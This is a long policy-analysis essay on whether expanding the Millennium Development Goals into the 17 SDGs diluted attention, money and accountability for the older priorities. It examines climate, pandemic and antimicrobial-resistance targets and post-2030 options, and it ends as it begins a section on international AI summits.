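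A marginal effect can still be important. Kenny calculates that at the death rates of 2000, 9.7 million of the children born in developing countries each year would die before they were five, so a 1 percent cut would prevent 97,000 deaths a year. If a longer list of goals halved such an effect, nearly 50,000 more children would die each year. A change that small would be almost impossible to detect in the statistics, which helps to explain why the two sides have found it so hard to persuade each other.

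### Critics who did not want the short list back

The development economist Lant Pritchett agreed with much of the criticism but welcomed the SDGs anyway. In the Center for Global Development's *The New Global Goals Spell the End of Kinky Development* (2015), he calls them "terrific because they will have no impact". He considers the MDGs worse than nothing because they focused governments and donors on too narrow an agenda, so he sees useless goals as an improvement.

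Pritchett calls a goal with a low bar "kinky". If a programme lifts everyone just up to the bar and does nothing more, a graph of people's well-being will have a kink at that point. In 2000, for example, 88 percent of Pakistanis already used an improved source of water. Halving the share without one would have helped only 6 percent of the population, although just 28 percent had water piped to their homes. Pritchett argues that a democratic government needs the support of its typical voter, and that the MDGs offered that voter very little in all but the poorest countries.

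Pritchett accepts that a short list can steer governments and that the SDGs would not, but he disagrees with Lomborg about whom development goals should serve. To someone who cares most about the worst-off, the remaining 12 percent of Pakistanis may be the right people to focus on. Lomborg's side is divided on this, since a chapter in *Prioritizing Development*, the book of cost–benefit studies he edited, defends "stretch" goals for the five billion people who are neither extremely poor nor prosperous by global standards. Pritchett's argument also depends on the MDGs having had enough influence to cause significant distortion.

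Critics on the left object to the content of the SDGs, not their number. A Common Dreams article (2015) criticizes the plan for ending poverty because it relies on economic growth, with a target of at least 7 percent a year in the least developed countries, and ignores the power of the rich to set the rules of the world economy. The anthropologist Jason Hickel similarly argues in Jacobin's *The Problem with Saving the World* that the goals aim to save the world without transforming it.

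Details of the text give this view some support. Langford notes that the target on income inequality doesn't specify how fast inequality should fall, and that China kept the word "democracy" out of the draft. Vandemoortele (2018), in *From simple-minded MDGs to muddle-headed SDGs*, regards inequality and the environment as the main challenges left after 2015 and says that the SDGs fail to address either because the relevant targets are deficient. He had helped design the MDGs, so his criticism did not come from opposition to short lists.

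Cutting the list to 19 targets would not meet this objection. Rich countries kept the Millennium goal on their own duties vague even though there were only seven other goals. The left-wing critics wanted firm commitments from powerful governments, and those governments could refuse to make them whatever the list's length.

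## What governments, agencies and funders did with the long list

Lomborg expected governments to go home in 2015 and pick a few of the 169 targets. They largely did, and they tended to pick subjects they were already working on. A list that changes so little of what governments do can't take much away from the priorities on it or do much to protect them. A shorter list might have protected them better.

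### New vocabulary, little new money

A 2022 review by Biermann and colleagues, cited in the online publication E-International Relations, found that the SDGs had little impact on laws, institutions or the allocation of resources. A team of 61 scholars assessed more than 3,000 studies, nearly all from 2016 to April 2021, for three kinds of effect. Discursive effects are changes in how people talk about policy, such as when a minister starts citing the goals to justify a budget. Normative effects are changes in laws or policies, and institutional effects are new or reorganised departments, committees or programmes.

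Most of the effects that researchers found were changes in how people talked about development. Many governments mentioned the goals in policy documents, and some set up units to carry them out. But researchers found little evidence that national governments had moved money because of the goals, either at home or in their aid. Governments tended to act on the goals that supported policies they had already chosen. Paraguay, for example, adopted its national plan for 2030 in 2014 and never merged it with the SDGs.

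Many of the studies rest on the assumption that if a policy came into line with the SDGs after 2015, the goals had caused the change. That would inflate the effects, so it can't explain why the review found such small ones. The evidence is thinner for the poorest countries, which were the main concern of the Millennium Development Goals, and it predates most of the pandemic's effects.

If the SDGs moved hardly any money, they can't have moved much away from child health or schooling. Dilution could still have occurred, though, because the comparison is with what a short list would have done over the same years. A short list might have attracted new money to the old subjects, as the donors' goals seem to have done in Clare Short's department. The review is therefore evidence against dilution only if a short list would have had about as little effect, and the evidence on the MDGs doesn't settle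 that.

Defenders value the change in vocabulary more highly. E-International Relations accepts many of the standard criticisms but argues that the goals also influence which aims governments consider legitimate. One example is the idea that rich countries have their own development problems. This may be a benefit, but the old priorities probably gained least from it, since governments had accepted reducing poverty and improving child survival as legitimate aims long before 2015.

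### Which goals governments picked

Governments report on the SDGs in Voluntary National Reviews, which they write themselves and present at a yearly UN forum. *Cherry‐picking the Sustainable Development Goals* (Forestier and Kim, 2020) analysed the reviews of 19 countries at various income levels and found that Goal 1, on poverty, and Goal 8, on growth and work, were by far the most widely prioritised.

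The pattern held regardless of a country's income, according to *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020), a summary by GLOBALGOALS, the project behind the study. Forestier and Kim also looked closely at Bhutan and Vietnam, where the favoured goals matched long-standing national policy. International organisations' money and authority may later have given them some influence over which projects went ahead.

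Poverty came out at or near the top, which counts against critics' fear that it would get lost among seventeen goals. The result is less reassuring for child survival, maternal health and schooling, which were not among the top two priorities. A government that puts growth and poverty first might have done so under any list.

The *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* from the Committee for Development Policy, a UN advisory body, counted which goals 45 countries covered in their reviews. Health, education, gender equality and peace each appeared in 44 reviews, while the oceans appeared in 33 and sustainable consumption in 37. The first six goals, which are closest to the old Millennium subjects, appeared in an average of 42.5 reviews, compared with 37 for the four environmental goals (12 to 15). Governments left out subjects that had gained their own goal in 2015 more often than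 they left out the old priorities.

Both studies depend on what governments wrote about themselves. A government can mention a goal without acting on it, which is probably why counting mentions shows much smaller differences than Forestier and Kim's analysis of priorities. Neither study could show whether a health minister spent less time on malaria than she would have with only eight goals. For poverty, though, the evidence suggests no loss of attention, because governments favoured it when they implemented the goals selectively.

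### International organisations kept to their own subjects

Some defenders of the SDGs hoped the goals would bring together organisations that had worked separately. *The impact of the Sustainable Development Goals on a network of 276 international organizations* (Bogers, Biermann and colleagues, 2022) tested this using 1.5 million hyperlinks between the organisations' websites, on the premise that organisations that work together tend to link to each other. Health bodies form a silo, for example, if they link mostly to each other and rarely to bodies concerned with housing or the climate.

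Bogers and colleagues found that the network of international organisations became more fragmented after the Sustainable Development Goals took effect, with silos growing around the seventeen subjects. This tendency was stronger among regional organisations and outside the UN. Silos weakened within the UN, so the goals may have had their intended effect there, according to Utrecht University's *SDGs have strengthened silos in network of international organisations* (2022).

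Hyperlinks are a rough measure of cooperation, since two agencies can run a project together without linking to each other's websites. The SDGs also applied to the whole world at once, so it is hard to tell whether they caused the change. Even so, the result is mildly reassuring about dilution. If a malaria programme still works mainly with other health bodies, the extra goals have probably not distracted it much. This separation disappoints supporters of integration, but it may have helped to protect the old priorities.

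[Re]Group's *Slaying the Dragon*, an article in a newsletter about international cooperation, also argues that this separation has an advantage. It describes the SDGs as weakly connected fields, many with their own treaties, experts and funding, and suggests that probably no one could usefully combine them.

The article also claims that the World Bank has lost interest in the goals. It says that in 2015 the Bank's annual report opened with strong endorsements of them from its president and executive directors, while the 2026 report cites them only twice, in internal classification codes. The article quotes neither report, so the claim rests on the article's description of them.

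Even if the claim is right, it would show that one large lender lost interest in the list as a whole, not that the old priorities lost out to the new ones. The Bank can lend money for clinics without mentioning Goal 3. Governments still support the list in public. In 2025, more than 170 of the 193 UN members backed General Assembly resolutions that referred to sustainable development, according to IISD's *SDSN Report Confirms Strong Global Commitment to SDGs Despite Headwinds* (2026), although such a vote requires very little of a government.

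### What "15 percent on track" means

The best-known figures on the SDGs measure progress towards the targets. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) rates progress on 139 of the 169 targets. The target counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rating | Share of the 139 targets | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| On track or already met | 15% | 21 |
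| Moderate progress | 21% | 29 |
| Marginal progress | 32% | 44 |
| Stagnation | 17% | 24 |
| Worse than at the start | 15% | 21 |

The UN has too little data to rate the other 30 targets. The 21 targets on track are 12 percent of all 169. That share would rise to 30 percent if every unrated target were also on track.

The 2025 figures were similar. About 35 percent of the targets had stalled or gone backwards, according to *UN SDG Report 2025 shows progress towards 35% targets stalled or reversing* (2025), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. A second article in the magazine reports that 18 percent were on track and another 18 percent had fallen below their 2015 level. It gives all 169 targets as the base, whereas the first article refers only to targets with measurable data. The first is probably right, given how the UN calculates the 2026 figures. The drop from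 18 to 15 percent amounts to only about four targets, so data revisions could account for it.

In its own 2026 assessment, the SDSN expects governments to achieve 16 percent of the targets by 2030. The two figures are close, but neither shows why the remaining targets are off track.

The United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) explains the ratings. If a target has a number for 2030, the UN calculates the average yearly change since the starting year, usually 2015, and assumes that it will continue. It then works out how much of the required distance the world will have covered:

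share of the distance = (expected value in 2030 − starting value) ÷ (target value − starting value)

A result of at least 0.95 counts as on track, 0.5 to 0.95 as moderate progress and 0.1 to 0.5 as marginal progress. The maternal mortality ratio, for example, fell from 228 in 2015 to 197 in 2023, or about 1.8 percent a year. At that pace it would reach about 173 in 2030. It would then have fallen by 55 of the 158 points needed to reach the target of 70, a result of 0.35, which counts as marginal progress.

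The UN rates a target without a number only by the yearly change, so it can get a better rating than a target with one for the same progress. An improvement of at least 2 percent a year counts as on track, and 1.25 to 2 percent as moderate progress. If governments had left the figure of 70 out of the maternal mortality target, the same fall of 1.8 percent a year would have earned the better rating of "moderate".

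In Target 17.6, governments promise to cooperate on science, technology and innovation and to share knowledge. The United Nations tracks this target by the number of fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people. Subscriptions grew by an average of 5.9 percent a year between 2015 and 2025, nearly three times the 2 percent threshold, so the UN counts the target as on track. Two governments could stop sharing research altogether without changing the rating. Fixed broadband is also still almost absent in low-income countries.

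[Re]Group found the broadband case while checking the 21 successes one by one, and raises similar doubts about target 3.9, on pollution. The UN rates that target as on track, although pollution kills 8.1 million people each year. The rating counts only deaths from accidental poisoning, not deaths from dirty air.

Averages can also hide a worsening problem. The UN's rating for Target 3.3 averages the scores for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, hepatitis B and a group of neglected tropical diseases, so the rating alone does not show that malaria got worse. New HIV infections fell by 30 percent between 2015 and 2024, while malaria cases rose from about 59 to 64 per 1,000 people at risk.

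The ratings would not measure dilution even if every indicator were excellent, because they compare results with the targets. Measuring dilution would require comparing results with what would have happened under a shorter list. Many targets may be off track because they were extremely ambitious, as the one on maternal mortality was. And even if 60 percent of the targets were on track, child health might still have received less money than it would have on a list of eight.

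### Slower progress, and other reasons for it

A more relevant comparison is the pace of progress on the Millennium Goals' subjects before and after 2015. The table gives levels for these subjects from *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), the UN Secretary-General's yearly report.

| Subject | 2015 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | Nearly 14% | 10% (2026) |
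| Undernourished people | 7.7% | 8.2% (2024) |
| Deaths of children under five | 6.1 million | 4.9 million (2024) |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | 228 | 197 (2023) |
| Malaria cases per 1,000 people at risk | About 59 | 64 (2024) |

Progress on child survival has clearly slowed. The death rate of children under five fell by 13 percent between 2015 and 2024, or about 1.5 percent a year, compared with about 3.9 percent a year in the developing world between 2000 and 2013. The two figures cover slightly different areas, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Some slowing might have happened anyway, because 134 countries have already met the target and have fewer deaths left to prevent.

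It is harder to establish that the decline in maternal mortality slowed. The ratio fell by about 2.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2015 and by 1.8 percent a year after that. At the earlier pace, it would have been about 188 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2023 instead of 197. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

For poverty, the timing suggests a cause other than the length of the list. The extreme poverty rate fell steadily from nearly 14 percent in 2015 to about 11 percent in 2019, jumped during the pandemic, and has since fallen to about 10 percent. The list had seventeen goals throughout, so its length can't by itself explain why progress was much faster before 2020 than afterwards. But poverty depends so heavily on economic growth that it isn't a sensitive test of what governments were paying attention to.

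Child marriage was not a Millennium target but was added in 2015 as target 5.3. The UN reports that progress against it has been twice as fast in the past decade as in the decade before. Defenders of the longer list could cite this as a benefit, but they would need to rule out other causes, as would critics who blame the list for slower progress on child survival.

The pandemic disrupted health services as well as incomes. The number of people falling ill with tuberculosis rose each year from 2021 to 2023, then fell in 2024. Such disruption would have harmed patients whether tuberculosis was on a list of eight goals or seventeen.

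Debt has put pressure on budgets for longer. Governments and companies in low- and middle-income countries paid $190 billion in interest on external debt in 2015 and $415 billion in 2024. But governments still choose which services to cut when interest payments rise, so dilution can still affect spending.

The global averages don't show whether progress slowed only in countries at war. If it did, there would be little reason to blame the longer list of goals, which would affect every country. War does its worst damage in particular places. According to the Secretary-General's report, the war in Gaza has erased an estimated 77 years of human development, and the war in Sudan has caused the world's largest displacement crisis. By mid-2025, more than 117 million people worldwide had fled their homes.

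Aid fell by 6.1 percent in 2024 and by much more in 2025. Most of the fall came too late to explain a slowdown in figures that end in 2023 or 2024. Five donors accounted for nearly 96 percent of the 2025 fall, and the United States alone for about three quarters. The decisions of a few governments explain the fall better than a list of goals that every government had adopted ten years earlier.

George W. Bush's administration increased aid for HIV/AIDS while refusing to recognise the MDGs, so American policy on such aid never depended much on a UN list. The American case therefore gives little support to the argument that a short list is most valuable when money runs short. The argument is still plausible, because a widely known promise to save children's lives might protect vaccination from cuts, while one promise among 169 would be easier to drop.

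### Did the old subjects lose money?

A test of whether the longer list diluted the older priorities would track aid and national budgets for each MDG subject from several years before 2015 until now, in dollars and as shares of the total. Total aid in 2025 was back to about its 2015 level in real terms, so any subject whose share of aid was clearly smaller than in 2015 also received less money.

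Such a loss would still not prove dilution, because some of health's main donors made the deepest cuts in 2025. The years before the large cuts would be a better test, but the evidence for those years is patchy.

The strongest evidence concerns American health aid. Carroll and colleagues found that nearly all of it went to programmes against particular diseases both before and after 2015. Several of these diseases, including HIV and malaria, were Millennium priorities. In the area where the largest donor had been most active, the new goals do not seem to have reduced the old ones' share of aid, at least in the first four years.

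Aid figures for 2024 are weak evidence of the new goals' effect, because they cover a single year long after 2015. Grants for reducing poverty came to $19.1 billion, 8.7 percent less than in 2023. Total aid fell by 6.1 percent, so poverty's share fell slightly if the UN adjusted both figures for inflation in the same way.

The share of public spending that governments worldwide devote to agriculture, which matters for hunger, reached a record 2.07 percent in 2019 and then fell to 1.83 percent in 2024. The record came four years after governments adopted the SDGs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the new subjects quickly reduced agriculture's share of spending. The later fall could have many causes. Governments also spent about 47 percent of their budgets on essential services such as education in 2024, but a figure for a single year can't show a trend.

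The evidence on resources contradicts dilution for one large block of aid and is missing for most of the rest. The OECD's records of aid by sector could show which subjects lost share after 2015, but a separate estimate would be needed to show what they would have received under a short list.

### More data, thin scrutiny

The SDGs have greatly increased the data available on governments' progress. The UN's database covered 115 indicators in 2016 and 233 in 2026, and the share of indicators with good country coverage rose from about a third to almost 70 percent. Funding for statistics in developing countries was 57 percent higher in 2023 than in 2015. Statistics is one area where the long list may have attracted extra resources rather than only dividing existing ones.

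The growth in data has been uneven. Health and water are among the best covered subjects, while gender equality, which had its own Millennium goal, is among the worst. According to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), no gender equality target is on track. IAEG-SDGs reports that many countries have found the set of indicators "overly complex". The group wants future goals to be simpler and more focused but still wide in scope.

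Data only helps accountability if someone uses it to question governments, and opportunities to do so are limited. In an interview with CIVICUS (2026), an international alliance of civil society groups, Nelya Rakhimova describes the yearly forum, where she coordinates the participation of NGOs and other outside groups in the national reviews. After each government presents its review, these outside groups get two minutes for comments and questions. In 2026 some governments told activists beforehand not to ask questions, and the UN's budget crisis shortened the whole forum. Haiti, Myanmar and the United States have never presented a review.

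The number of goals also affects how often each is reviewed in depth. The forum reviews five goals a year, so each of the seventeen comes up about every three or four years. At the same rate, each of eight goals would come up every year or two. The forum now reviews child mortality, maternal health and the major infectious diseases together with the rest of the health targets.

This looks like dilution of accountability, and it follows directly from the longer list. But to show a loss, researchers would need to know how closely anyone questioned governments about these subjects before 2015. A brief discussion every few years may not be worth much anyway. Rakhimova calls the national reviews a weak accountability mechanism. She sees the main problems as finance, accountability and poor implementation, and doesn't blame the length of the list.

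### The old promises kept their wording

There is little sign that the old priorities were worded less precisely in the new goals. Maternal mortality still had a numerical target and a deadline, and the target for extreme poverty changed from halving it to ending it.

Vagueness is a bigger problem among the subjects governments added. According to IAEG-SDGs, politicians consulted statisticians late or only occasionally, and so adopted many targets that are hard to measure. With 169 targets to track, statisticians may also have had to settle for whatever figures were available, such as using broadband subscriptions to measure scientific cooperation.

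## What happened to severe risks inside the long list

Climate change, pandemics and antimicrobial resistance all came up in the Open Working Group, and all three resemble catastrophic AI risk in being severe and global. Antimicrobial resistance means that bacteria and other microbes survive drugs that used to kill them, so ordinary infections become dangerous again. None of the three had its own target among the Millennium Development Goals, although one indicator tracked carbon dioxide emissions. They therefore had no targets to lose when the list grew, and they fared very differently from one another in the Sustainable Development Goals.

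| Risk | Place in the SDGs | Dedicated regime in 2015 | Main later development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Goal 13, with five targets | UN climate convention of 1992 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 |
| Pandemics | Target 3.d, without a number or date | International Health Regulations of 2005 | Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025 but not in force |
| Antimicrobial resistance | No target | A WHO action plan, but no treaty | An indicator, added in 2020 |

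### A climate goal without a temperature limit

In July 2014 governments still disagreed about whether climate change needed its own goal. Some wanted to work it into the other goals, while others thought the list would be incomplete without a separate one. Supporters of a separate goal won, and during the final week governments added a call for "urgent action" to its title.

The climate targets became weaker. The draft of 18 July included a target, 13.4, on reducing global emissions to hold warming below 2°C, but the proposal the group adopted on 19 July left it out. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, governments deleted the target as part of a compromise and moved similar words to the introduction. The five remaining targets cover resilience, national planning, education, finance and poorer countries' capacity to plan. The only amount in them is the $100 billion a year that richer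 countries had already promised under the UN climate convention. A government could plausibly claim progress on all five while its emissions rose.

The argument was partly about which forum should decide. Some governments said a temperature target would prejudge the negotiations under the climate convention, which were due to end in Paris in December 2015. Others called the convention weak and warned against letting climate change be "held hostage". Goal 13 kept a footnote, over some countries' objections, that names the convention as the primary forum for negotiating the global response.

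Removing the temperature limit made the wording less precise, but it doesn't look like dilution, because nobody needed to remove it to make room for the oceans or cities. The objection to the limit was that another forum was already dealing with it, and governments could have raised the same objection to a list of eight goals.

Other treaties helped make the SDGs more precise. Target 14.5, to conserve at least 10 percent of coastal and marine areas by 2020, uses a figure that governments had agreed under the biodiversity convention in 2010. Copying a number from a finished agreement was probably easier than setting one while talks were still going on. Target 14.6 is an exception because it set a 2020 deadline for prohibiting some fishing subsidies while talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO) were still open. In 2017 WTO ministers repeated much of the target's wording when they promised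 to finish those talks, and they reached a first agreement in 2022. A target on a long list may therefore have helped a dedicated regime to act, though two years after the deadline.

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement less than three months after the SDGs. They agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, which is stricter than the deleted target. Each country must submit an emissions plan every five years and report regularly on its progress. Governments also review their combined progress every five years. But each government chooses the size of its own cuts and faces no penalty for missing them. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

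The global temperature in 2025 was 1.43°C above pre-industrial levels, according to UN figures in allAfrica's *'Shared Blueprint for Peace'* (2026). The Paris limits concern long-term averages, so a single year cannot breach them, but very little room remains below 1.5°C. The climate regime gave governments a precise target and a timetable, but they still have not cut emissions fast enough.

Deleting target 13.4 probably did little harm, because governments agreed to a stronger version in Paris 17 months later. They could not have been sure of that in 2014. The 2009 Copenhagen talks on a broad climate deal had failed to produce a treaty, and if Paris had failed too, the SDGs would have had no temperature target as a fallback. The compromise may also have helped the Paris talks a little. Brazil's delegate said at the group's closing meeting that he hoped his country's concessions on climate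 change would build trust for the climate negotiations.

### One target for every health emergency

In target 3.d, governments promise to strengthen all countries' capacity for "early warning, risk reduction, and management of national and global health risks". The target has no numerical goal or deadline and does not mention pandemics. It is one of thirteen under the health goal, and some delegates wanted to move it to Goal 17 because it was about building capacity. Governments spent much more of the discussion on reproductive health and patent rules for medicines, while the largest Ebola epidemic on record was already spreading in West Africa.

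Most of the more than 11,000 Ebola deaths occurred before governments approved the final text in September 2015, yet governments left target 3.d, on health preparedness, almost unchanged. By then they were unwilling to reopen most of the text. A shorter list would have been easier to reopen, so this reluctance may be a hidden drawback of a long one. But a short list might not have included preparedness at all, since the MDGs didn't.

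The first indicator for target 3.d came from a dedicated regime. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding WHO agreement, countries must be able to detect outbreaks, report them and respond. In the last years before COVID-19, governments scored themselves on 13 capacities, such as laboratories and disease surveillance, and a country's result was the average:

preparedness score = sum of the 13 capacity scores ÷ 13

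A country that scored 80 percent on twelve capacities and 20 percent on laboratories would have an overall score of about 75 percent, even though it might be unable to identify a new virus. The world average in 2019 was a little over 60 percent.

Outside experts did not necessarily judge preparedness better than governments did. The Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking, placed the United States and Britain first and second in 2019. Both later had higher death rates from COVID-19 than many countries ranked far below them. The ranking measured countries' capacity to respond, which was little guide to how well their leaders would use it.

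Target 3.d had no fund of its own, and most new money for preparedness after 2015 seems to have been a response to Ebola. The World Bank created a pandemic insurance scheme, which paid out about $196 million to 64 poor countries in April 2020, after COVID-19 had spread around the world. Each country received about $3 million on average.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a fund for vaccine research, did better. It started in 2017 with $460 million from three governments and two foundations. Before the pandemic it had paid for work on a vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, and it began funding COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020. CEPI is good evidence that a dedicated fund can keep work going between emergencies, but there is little sign that target 3.d led to its creation.

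### What the Pandemic Agreement has added so far

WHO's members decided in 2021 to negotiate a new agreement on pandemics. On 19 May 2025, 124 countries voted in favour of it, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly why multilateralism needs more solidarity*, and WHO's members adopted it the next day. The United States did not take part in the vote, according to IISD's *WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement*. The agreement covers prevention, health workers, research, technology transfer, supply chains and finance.

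The Pandemic Agreement is still not in force. Under the resolution published by WHO (2025), countries can sign it only after they have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens. It then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

The annex is meant to ensure that countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that richer countries want rapid sharing but have resisted making drug companies and other users sign enforceable contracts with WHO. Under some proposals, users of the data could stay anonymous. Developing countries fear that without enforceable contracts they would give up the data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines.

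Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In November they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Almost seven years after COVID-19 appeared, the main treaty written in response to it is still not in force.

The dispute resembles the one over means of implementation in 2014, and giving pandemics their own treaty did not end that dispute. The Pandemic Agreement is also broad for a treaty on one subject, with a preamble that mentions climate change, poverty, hunger and antimicrobial resistance. Think Global Health calls its adoption a modest victory because the duties on finance and technology transfer are not concrete enough.

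Governments made faster progress by changing existing rules. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations to create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that spreads widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupts society or trade. The change took effect in September 2025.

### Antimicrobial resistance gets an indicator

Throughout the last week of drafting in July 2014, one delegate kept asking for the health goal to mention antimicrobials. The final goal didn't mention them, although the introduction to the 2015 resolution includes a promise to address growing antimicrobial resistance. Researchers later estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and contributed to 4.95 million in all. The direct deaths alone outnumbered those from either HIV or malaria that year, both of which are named in target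 3.3.

Resistance got onto the list through a technical review. In March 2020 the UN Statistical Commission approved a second indicator for target 3.d, covering bloodstream infections with two kinds of bacteria, *Staphylococcus aureus* and *E. coli*. For each kind, the calculation is:

resistant share = resistant infections ÷ infections tested × 100

If a hospital tests 200 *E. coli* infections and finds 60 resistant, it reports 30 percent resistance. If its doctors send samples only from patients whose first treatment failed, it might test 80 and find 50 resistant, or about 63 percent. The indicator is therefore hard to compare between countries that test different kinds of patients.

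The statisticians could add the indicator without reopening the text governments had negotiated. But target 3.d still doesn't mention drug resistance, so it doesn't commit governments to reducing the problem the indicator measures.

Governments made firmer promises on antimicrobial resistance outside the SDGs. WHO's members adopted an action plan in May 2015, and the UN General Assembly held special meetings on resistance in 2016 and 2024. In 2024, governments set an aim of reducing the deaths to which resistance contributes by 10 percent by 2030, compared with 2019, or roughly 500,000 fewer deaths a year. The aim isn't binding, but it has a number and a deadline, and governments set neither for resistance in the SDGs.

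Resistance did worst of the three risks on the long list, but probably not because of the list's length. One delegate's repeated request suggests that few governments were pressing for its inclusion, and with so little support it would have been even less likely to get onto a list of eight or ten.

### The proposal to take the list apart

Some people now think severe risks don't belong on a general list of goals. [Re]Group's *Slaying the Dragon* proposes "unbundling the agenda" after 2030. Its author counts eleven places where governments called the SDGs integrated and indivisible, and argues that the SDGs were never either of those things.

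Targets under the same goal can depend on different experts and rules. Goal 15, on land and biodiversity, includes separate targets on sharing the profits from genetic material, on invasive species, and on including nature in national accounts. Countries that supply genetic material, for example, can claim part of the profits under the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty under the biodiversity convention. Governments have also replaced some of the biodiversity targets that the SDGs matched in 2015, so parts of the SDG list are now older than the convention's current targets.

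The author warns that anyone who tries to combine all this work will produce "grey goo". The pathogen-sharing talks support the point, since negotiators had to learn how laboratories and databases work before they could tell what they disagreed about. A general forum on development would rarely have time for negotiators to learn such details.

The article draws on a report by the Future of Development Cooperation Coalition, which is preparing recommendations on the future of aid. The coalition divides development into ending deprivation and protecting people in crises, transforming economies, tackling threats that cross borders, and sharing knowledge. According to the article, most work on cross-border threats such as disease and climate change already happens through treaties, funds and scientific bodies. The author therefore asks whether these subjects still need a place among the global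 goals.

This description fits climate change and biodiversity well, but it fits the other risks less well. The observation about separate fields comes from a study of the 21 targets that the UN rates as on track, and those may be the subjects with the best-developed institutions. Antimicrobial resistance still has no treaty, and the new pandemic treaty isn't in force. If governments dropped both risks from the general list before strengthening the regimes that deal with them, they would be accountable for fewer promises.

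### Do dedicated regimes protect a priority?

The unbundling proposal assumes that a regime does more for a problem than a place on the list does. The three risks seem to support this, because climate change had the strongest regime and got the most precise commitments. But the regime may not have caused the commitments, since climate change also had more scientists, campaigners and ministries behind it, and they could have won both.

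An invented example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose there are twenty global problems, ten with strong political support and ten with weak support. Eight of the strongly supported problems have a dedicated regime, but only two of the others do. Suppose also that regimes have no effect, and that governments make good progress on 70 percent of the strongly supported problems and 20 percent of the rest. The expected rates of progress are:

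with a regime: (8 × 70% + 2 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 60%

without a regime: (2 × 70% + 8 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 30%

Problems with a regime would do twice as well, even though the regimes contributed nothing.

The history of health regimes suggests that this is a serious worry. Governments rewrote the International Health Regulations after the SARS outbreak of 2003, CEPI followed Ebola, and the Pandemic Agreement followed COVID-19. Each time, the emergency created the political support for the new regime. Even binding rules do not ensure action. Most countries missed the original 2012 deadline for building the capacities that the International Health Regulations required.

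Better evidence would come from following one problem over time and looking for work that would have stopped without the regime. CEPI's coronavirus research before 2020 is a plausible case, because few other funders were interested in a disease with so few patients. American health aid is a more ambiguous case. Nearly all of it still went to programmes against particular diseases after the list of goals grew, as one would expect if established programmes keep their funding. But American politicians had chosen to support those programmes in the first place, and when the United States cut its aid in 2025, health was especially exposed.

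A regime probably does protect a priority somewhat, because it has staff, a budget and meetings that continue after public interest fades. It protects the priority much less when a major government withdraws, as the United States has from the Paris Agreement. Predictions of how a new regime would do should therefore start with which governments would fund it and stay in it.

### The case for one agenda, and the talks in 2027

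Antimicrobial resistance is perhaps the best argument against unbundling. Doctors and farmers both use antibiotics, and resistant bacteria spread through hospitals, livestock and sewage, so no single ministry or treaty body is in charge of the whole problem. A shared agenda provides a reason to bring these groups together, although the SDGs have done little to do so yet. Separate regimes also need separate delegations, and a small country may be able to send someone to one negotiation on global goals but not to a dozen specialised ones.

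Mark Lawrence, a director of the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS) in Germany, argues in RIFS's *The Post-2030 Agenda* (2026) that the next agenda should keep the existing goals and add new subjects. He says the SDGs rest on human rights that will still be valid after 2030, and that meeting every goal would not be enough to make societies sustainable. He also expects new technology and environmental change to alter what sustainability requires. His argument is a good reason to revise the list from time to time, but he doesn't explain how governments should choose among the subjects on it.

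Inter Press Service's *Beyond 2030* (2026), an opinion article by Catherine Mbengue, proposes a compromise that would link the next set of goals to existing human rights reviews, including one that covers all 193 UN members. The SDGs have given governments a shared vocabulary and a system of statistics, which she thinks they should not discard lightly. But the SDGs' national reviews are voluntary, and nobody can make a government act on the results. Recommendations from the human rights reviews are also hard to enforce, but the reviews are repeated regularly, so other governments and campaigners can check whether a country has responded. Governments could similarly link goals on health emergencies to reviews under the International Health Regulations.

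Others care less about the number of goals than about who pays for them. Jeffrey Sachs told Down To Earth (*Hamburg Sustainability Conference 2026*) that he wants to keep the framework but concentrate on the means of implementation. *The world needs a new bargain* (2026), an opinion article in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, calls for "fewer new promises and more enforceable delivery". It predicts that African governments will support a new framework only if it strengthens delivery on issues such as climate finance and debt. It also predicts resistance from governments that will agree to broad aims but not to binding commitments.

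Formal negotiations on what follows the SDGs are due to begin at the UN General Assembly in autumn 2027, according to *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030* (Koehler, 2026). Informal discussions have already started in the EU, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. African governments may again try to agree on their priorities in advance. *Africa shaped the global 2030 development agenda* notes that they did so in 2014 and that several of their priorities later appeared in the SDGs. In April 2026 a regional forum in Addis Ababa called for Africans to work actively and collectively to shape the new framework.

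Governments could extend the SDGs, revise them, replace them or leave more of the work to dedicated regimes, and no option has clearly prevailed so far. Some governments have been reluctant to discuss the next set of goals because doing so might look like giving up on the present one. Lawrence worries that governments have waited too long, and he wants the next goals to cover new subjects, including the opportunities and risks of AI.

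## How international AI agendas have widened since 2023

Governments held their first AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and focused mainly on the most capable AI systems and the harm they might do. When they met in New Delhi in February 2026, safety was one of seven themes. The UN took up AI over the same period, with its own list of seven themes. Each host government chose the subjects of its own summit and led the drafting of a new text, whereas the SDGs came out of a single negotiation.

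### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The table compares the main texts from each summit and includes promises that companies made there.

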